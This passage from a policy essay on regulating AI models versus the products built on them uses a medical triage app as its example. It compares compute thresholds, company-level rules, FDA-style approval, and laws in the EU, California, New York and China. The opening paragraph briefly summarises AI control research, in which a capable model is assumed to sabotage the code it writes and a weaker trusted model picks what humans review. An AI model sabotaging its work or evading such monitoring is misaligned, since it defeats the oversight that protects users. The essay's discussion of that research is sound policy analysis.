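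A system maker can still limit the damage without finding the cause. The nurse rule and UpDoc's limit on each dose adjustment would keep working even if a model tried to get around them. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) developed this approach for more capable models. It assumed that a strong model might be trying to sabotage the code it wrote, and used a weaker but trusted model to choose which pieces humans should check.

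This is a good reason to regulate wrappers even when the fault is in the model, but such regulation works best where the model's job is small. The triage app relies so heavily on its model that the nurse rule cannot make up for a complete failure, and sending many more conversations to nurses would defeat much of the app's purpose. A developer that looked for the fault before release could protect the app without sending nurses those extra conversations.

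### One flaw in many products

A regulator that reviews products one at a time can miss a risk that depends on how many of them share a part. Suppose 50 triage apps each miss 20 emergencies a month. In any given month, each model has a 2% chance of a bad update that doubles the misses. The apps could use 50 different models or all use the same one:

| | 50 different models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
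| Chance that a given app gets a bad update in a month | 2% | 2% |
| Average extra misses a month across all the apps | 20 | 20 |
| Typical pattern | About one app fails each month | All 50 fail together about once in four years |
| Extra misses in a month when every app fails | Extremely unlikely to happen | 1,000 |

A review of any single app would give the same result in both columns. But hospitals could find it much harder to cope with an extra 1,000 missed emergencies in one month than with an extra 20 a month for 50 months. Patients who distrusted one app would also find the same fault in the others. Something similar happened in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Otherwise unrelated hospitals, banks and airlines lost service on the same day.

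Using models from different developers helps less than the table suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The triage app's backup model might therefore fail on many of the conversations that the main model gets wrong, so the app's maker should test the two models for shared mistakes.

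Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* discusses harm that accumulates more slowly, using the example of smartphones, which some people blame for worse mental health among teenagers. If they are right, the harm came from the spread of many phones and apps, and a review of the first iPhone would not have revealed it. Triage apps could strain hospitals in a similar way. One overcautious app could cause 4,900 needless visits a month, which a city might absorb, but fifty such apps would cause 245,000.

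Regulators of finished products can deal with part of this problem. A shared fault is easier to detect in pooled incident reports than in 50 separate ones, and the developer can then correct it for everyone at once. EU financial regulators have gone further. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, they identify the technology suppliers that many banks and insurers depend on and oversee those suppliers directly. The first list, in November 2025, included the largest cloud companies. A medical regulator with similar powers could oversee a foundation model once enough devices relied on it, but it would then be regulating the model's developer as well as the devices.

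### Regulating large developers as companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should focus on the few companies at the frontier of AI, partly because of the problems with compute thresholds. These thresholds trigger duties once a developer has used a certain amount of computing power to train a model.

SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations was a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed the bill. The model worked through problems before answering and did better on many tasks when given more time. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute had become a poorer guide to ability because developers could now get much of the same benefit by using more compute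 on each answer.

A fixed threshold for training compute covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047's supporters tried to prevent this by adding a second condition, that training had cost at least $100 million. Regulators also have to decide which computing counts toward the threshold. A developer might use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed training run from an earlier point. If two states counted this computing differently, the law could cover a model in one state but not in the other.

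Lawmakers could instead apply the rules to models with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage developers from looking for such abilities, because finding one would bring new legal duties. They don't object to proxies in principle. A threshold can still exclude the great majority of models with little effort. Their criticism is strongest when a law relies on one number and nobody has the power or the expertise to revise it.

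They object to rules on use because these reach far more companies. They discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments when a system could materially affect people's access to things like jobs, insurance or health care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. The assessments could also require technical knowledge of the AI that few of these companies had.

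Ball and Ramakrishnan use a small business as their example, although they say HB 1709 exempted users that the federal government classes as small businesses, so its burden on users would have fallen mainly on medium-sized and large companies. Texas later passed a much narrower law. HB 1709 is a good argument against vague definitions of use, but a weaker one against device law. Device law places most of the work on the manufacturer, so the hospital that offers the triage app doesn't have to write the app's risk analysis.

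Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law instead apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on developing advanced AI, for example $1 billion a year. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Start-ups would be exempt, and lawmakers would not have to revise the rule whenever training methods changed.

Some writers compare AI developers to banks. Once a company has shipped a drug, its later actions don't normally make that drug more dangerous. A bank provides services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe account risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Medical software is closer to a bank account in this respect, because a silent update can change a triage app's advice after a hospital has started using it. The comparison therefore also supports continuous supervision of companies that make medical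 software.

Some dangers at a developer have little to do with any one model's properties. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a valuable training method. Two models that are harmless separately could be dangerous together, for instance if one can act independently and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon. A company-wide rule could cover all of these.

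Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be. The mildest version would require a developer to regularly disclose major new capabilities in any model it was training, storing or using, along with its tests and precautions. This would cover an unreleased model that could now find weaknesses in cryptography. Stricter versions would require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the constant supervision of nuclear power stations.

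A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that a handful of well-known developers would struggle to hide. They take the spread of dangerous models beyond the largest companies more seriously, and admit they have no very good answer to it. A spending threshold might also miss a company that reached the frontier cheaply, so lawmakers may need to combine it with a threshold for models.

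The proposal deals well with harm during development and behaviour that forms in training, the first and third gaps above. It would do nothing about most defects in the triage app, because the app's maker spends far less than $1 billion and a developer could meet every duty on catastrophic risk while its model missed heart attacks. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the distinctive risks of frontier AI, so lawmakers could adopt it alongside device law.

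Leicht would move further away from rules on products. He favours policies on what goes into AI, including the companies that build it and control over data and computing power. He thinks regulators applying product rules count a technology's harms but not its benefits elsewhere. A model might tutor millions of children and also help some criminals, and no single regulator would weigh the two. He adds that as agents become more independent, it will be harder to treat them as tools whose users or developers are responsible for everything they do.

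Leicht's criticism applies better to general chatbots than to medical devices. The FDA does weigh a device's benefits against its risks, and it is considering whether to compare some generative products with having no care. Leicht accepts that his approach would allow "some preventable near-future harms". For patients who use the triage app, those could include heart attacks that ordinary product testing would have prevented. But he is right that product rules don't normally apply to models a company uses only internally.

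### Approving foundation models as the FDA approves devices

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on the FDA to support approval of foundation models themselves. At set points during development and again before release, developers would have to prove to a regulator that a model is safe, and oversight would continue afterwards. The institute argues that a fault in a foundation model can spread to every product built on it, and that the companies building those products often can't find or correct the fault.

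The proposal would address some of the gaps in system rules. A regulator could check during training how a developer contains its experiments, and check before release what would happen if someone removed the safeguards from downloadable weights. The proposal's weak point is the standard of proof. The FDA asks whether a device is safe and effective for its intended use, but a foundation model may have thousands of uses. A regulator could more realistically check a model for a short list of severe dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, but approval on that basis would not show that the model was fit for a particular use, such as recognising a heart attack.

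Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, examines the comparison with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government's permission to sell depends at least partly on the results. They find several respects in which it fits frontier AI poorly:

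- The product is hard to define, because developers keep changing a model and combining it with other software.
- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms, or even list them all.
- The harm may spread, so a trial can endanger people outside it.
- Many parties share the work of building, adapting and using a model, and the regulator may not know whom to hold responsible.

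The triage app does better on every criterion. Its maker can specify one version of the model and wrapper. Doctors know what a missed emergency is and can estimate the harm it does. A failure mainly affects the app's own patients, and one company is responsible for the product. These criteria therefore support the FDA's decision to evaluate the finished device, although they were meant to test a different proposal. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of the third difficulty, because the test itself harmed an outsider.

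Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work for frontier models. They think regulators could learn from other kinds of AI rules and that better tests would remove some of the obstacles. Reporting requirements for developers would be a sensible first step, because a regulator would learn which experiments are informative before it had to base approval on them.

### Laws with duties at both levels

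Several governments now have separate rules for models and for products built with them. These governments' rules differ most in what a model's developer must tell the company that makes the product.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties for models | Main duties for products | What passes between the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers document general-purpose models, and assess and reduce the risks of the most capable ones | Makers of high-risk systems manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations |
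| California and New York | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Operators of companion chatbots disclose that they are AI and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Only what the developer publishes |
| China | Companies assess and file models before offering them to the public | Makers of apps built on filed models register the apps | The model's name and filing number |

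The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets its duties under the Act. Unlike the company's older internal framework, it depends on legal compute thresholds.

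This threshold is open to Ball and Ramakrishnan's criticism, but the Commission can revise it and can also designate a model below it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. Otherwise, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. It is therefore uncertain how far the Act applies to an experiment that never leads to a product.

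The 2026 amendments changed the duties for systems more than those for models. High-risk systems in listed fields such as employment now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. In the meantime, the triage app's model may already be subject to duties under the Act, while the app itself is subject mainly to device law.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a further change that could make this division permanent. It would move medical devices to a different part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply directly, though EU lawmakers could add similar requirements later through device law. The proposal has support from device companies, which would avoid two overlapping sets of rules. The model developer's duties would stay in place, so the triage app's maker would still be entitled to documentation.

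That documentation must be good enough for the maker to understand what the model can and can't do. If a developer doesn't provide it, the maker can complain to the Commission. But the Act doesn't require a developer to measure how often its model misses heart attacks. The developer must keep the documentation up to date but doesn't have to warn the maker before an update, so the maker still needs a contract for that.

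California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This partly covers the period before a model's release, which rules on deployed systems miss.

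New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same design as SB 53, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Both laws concern disasters rather than ordinary defects. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The triage app's 20 missed emergencies a month would not qualify. Under SB 53, even a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that damages only computers may not have to be reported on that ground.

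The same states regulate some finished products separately. New York's law on AI companions and California's SB 243 require companies that operate companion chatbots to tell users they are not talking to a person, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws cover products like Character.AI but probably not the triage app. California's AB 489 is more relevant to the app because it bars companies from suggesting that an AI's advice comes from a licensed health professional.

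Neither state connects the two kinds of law. A chatbot's operator must respond to suicidal users even if the model's developer has not told it how the model behaves in long conversations. The operator can read the developer's public report, but that report only has to cover general matters such as intended uses, plus catastrophic risks if the developer is large. An operator with little bargaining power may learn about other faults only from its own users.

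In China, a company that offers a generative AI service to the public must assess the service's security and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator has applied this to most public chatbots. A company whose app calls a model that has already been through this process can usually register the app with the regulator's local office instead, which is simpler. The app must display the model's name and filing number.

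The assessment is mainly about content. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The main risks the standard covers include political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. A 10% failure rate would be far too high for recognising emergencies, and passing such a test is little evidence that a model gives sound medical advice. The rules also exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer their service to the Chinese public, so they don't cover experiments inside a laboratory.

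The filing number is still a useful idea for other countries, where some products' public records, such as UpDoc's, don't name the model. A patient in China can look up the model behind a registered app. If that model became worse at recognising heart attacks, investigators could identify other apps that use it. The number doesn't identify the exact version, so they would still need the developer's records to find out which conversations an update had affected.
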